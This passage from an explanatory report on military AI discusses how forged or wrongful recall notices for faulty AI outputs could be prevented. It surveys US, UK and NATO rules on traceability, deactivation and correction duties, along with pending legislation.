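The easier it is to stop an attack with a message, the more an enemy gains by forging one. A forged recall could remove a real missile launcher from a target list or lead a headquarters to disregard a true warning. A forged message that reinstated a recalled report could be even worse, because it might put a school back on the target list.

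Digital signatures prevent the simplest forgeries. The originator's software signs each notice with a secret key, and the recipient's software checks the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes a word, the check fails. The notice also needs a serial number and a date, or an enemy could resend an old, valid recall.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a recall is legitimate, because someone may have stolen the key or an official may have misused it. Large recalls could require two people to sign, and recipients could phone the originator on a separate line. Marking affected records instead of deleting them also limits the damage from a wrongful recall. These precautions take time, which a commander may not have.

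The proof required for a message could depend on what acting on it would change. An unsigned warning that a target is a school might justify delaying a planned strike for ten minutes while someone calls back, but it should not be enough to remove the target permanently. Pausing because of an unsigned message would be riskier in air defence, where an enemy could imitate a pilot calling "stop shooting at us" just before a real missile arrived.

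### What current military AI rules require

The US intelligence agencies' 2020 recall memorandum creates the strongest existing duty to pass on corrections, but it is not about AI. The public rules written specifically for military or intelligence AI do not appear to require anything similar for faulty AI outputs.

| Rule | What it offers | Where it falls short on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence recall memorandum (2020) | Notices to recipients and warnings about derived products | Does not mention AI or military commands |
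| US Intelligence Community Directive 505 (2025) | AI outputs traceable to their inputs, where practicable | Traces back to sources more than forward to users |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Human judgement over force, and ways to deactivate autonomous weapons | Does not cover software that only plans missions or proposes targets |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Management of an AI system's risks throughout its life | No evident recall procedure for individual outputs |
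| NATO's principles for responsible AI (2021) | Traceability, and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves | No evident duty to warn people who used its outputs |

Switching off a faulty system prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in the files. The British and NATO texts are general, and more detailed procedures may exist in classified orders.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House bill that would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a Senate proposal that would require autonomous weapons to let people intervene or terminate an action, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would make it easier to find the cause of an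 error, but somebody would still have to tell the other people who had used the same data. The Pentagon office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The defence law for fiscal 2026 already includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lawfare warns that the Pentagon may apply it with less attention to safety than its text suggests, because the department has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities". Officials could easily treat an expiry lock as such a barrier, since it works by slowing people down.
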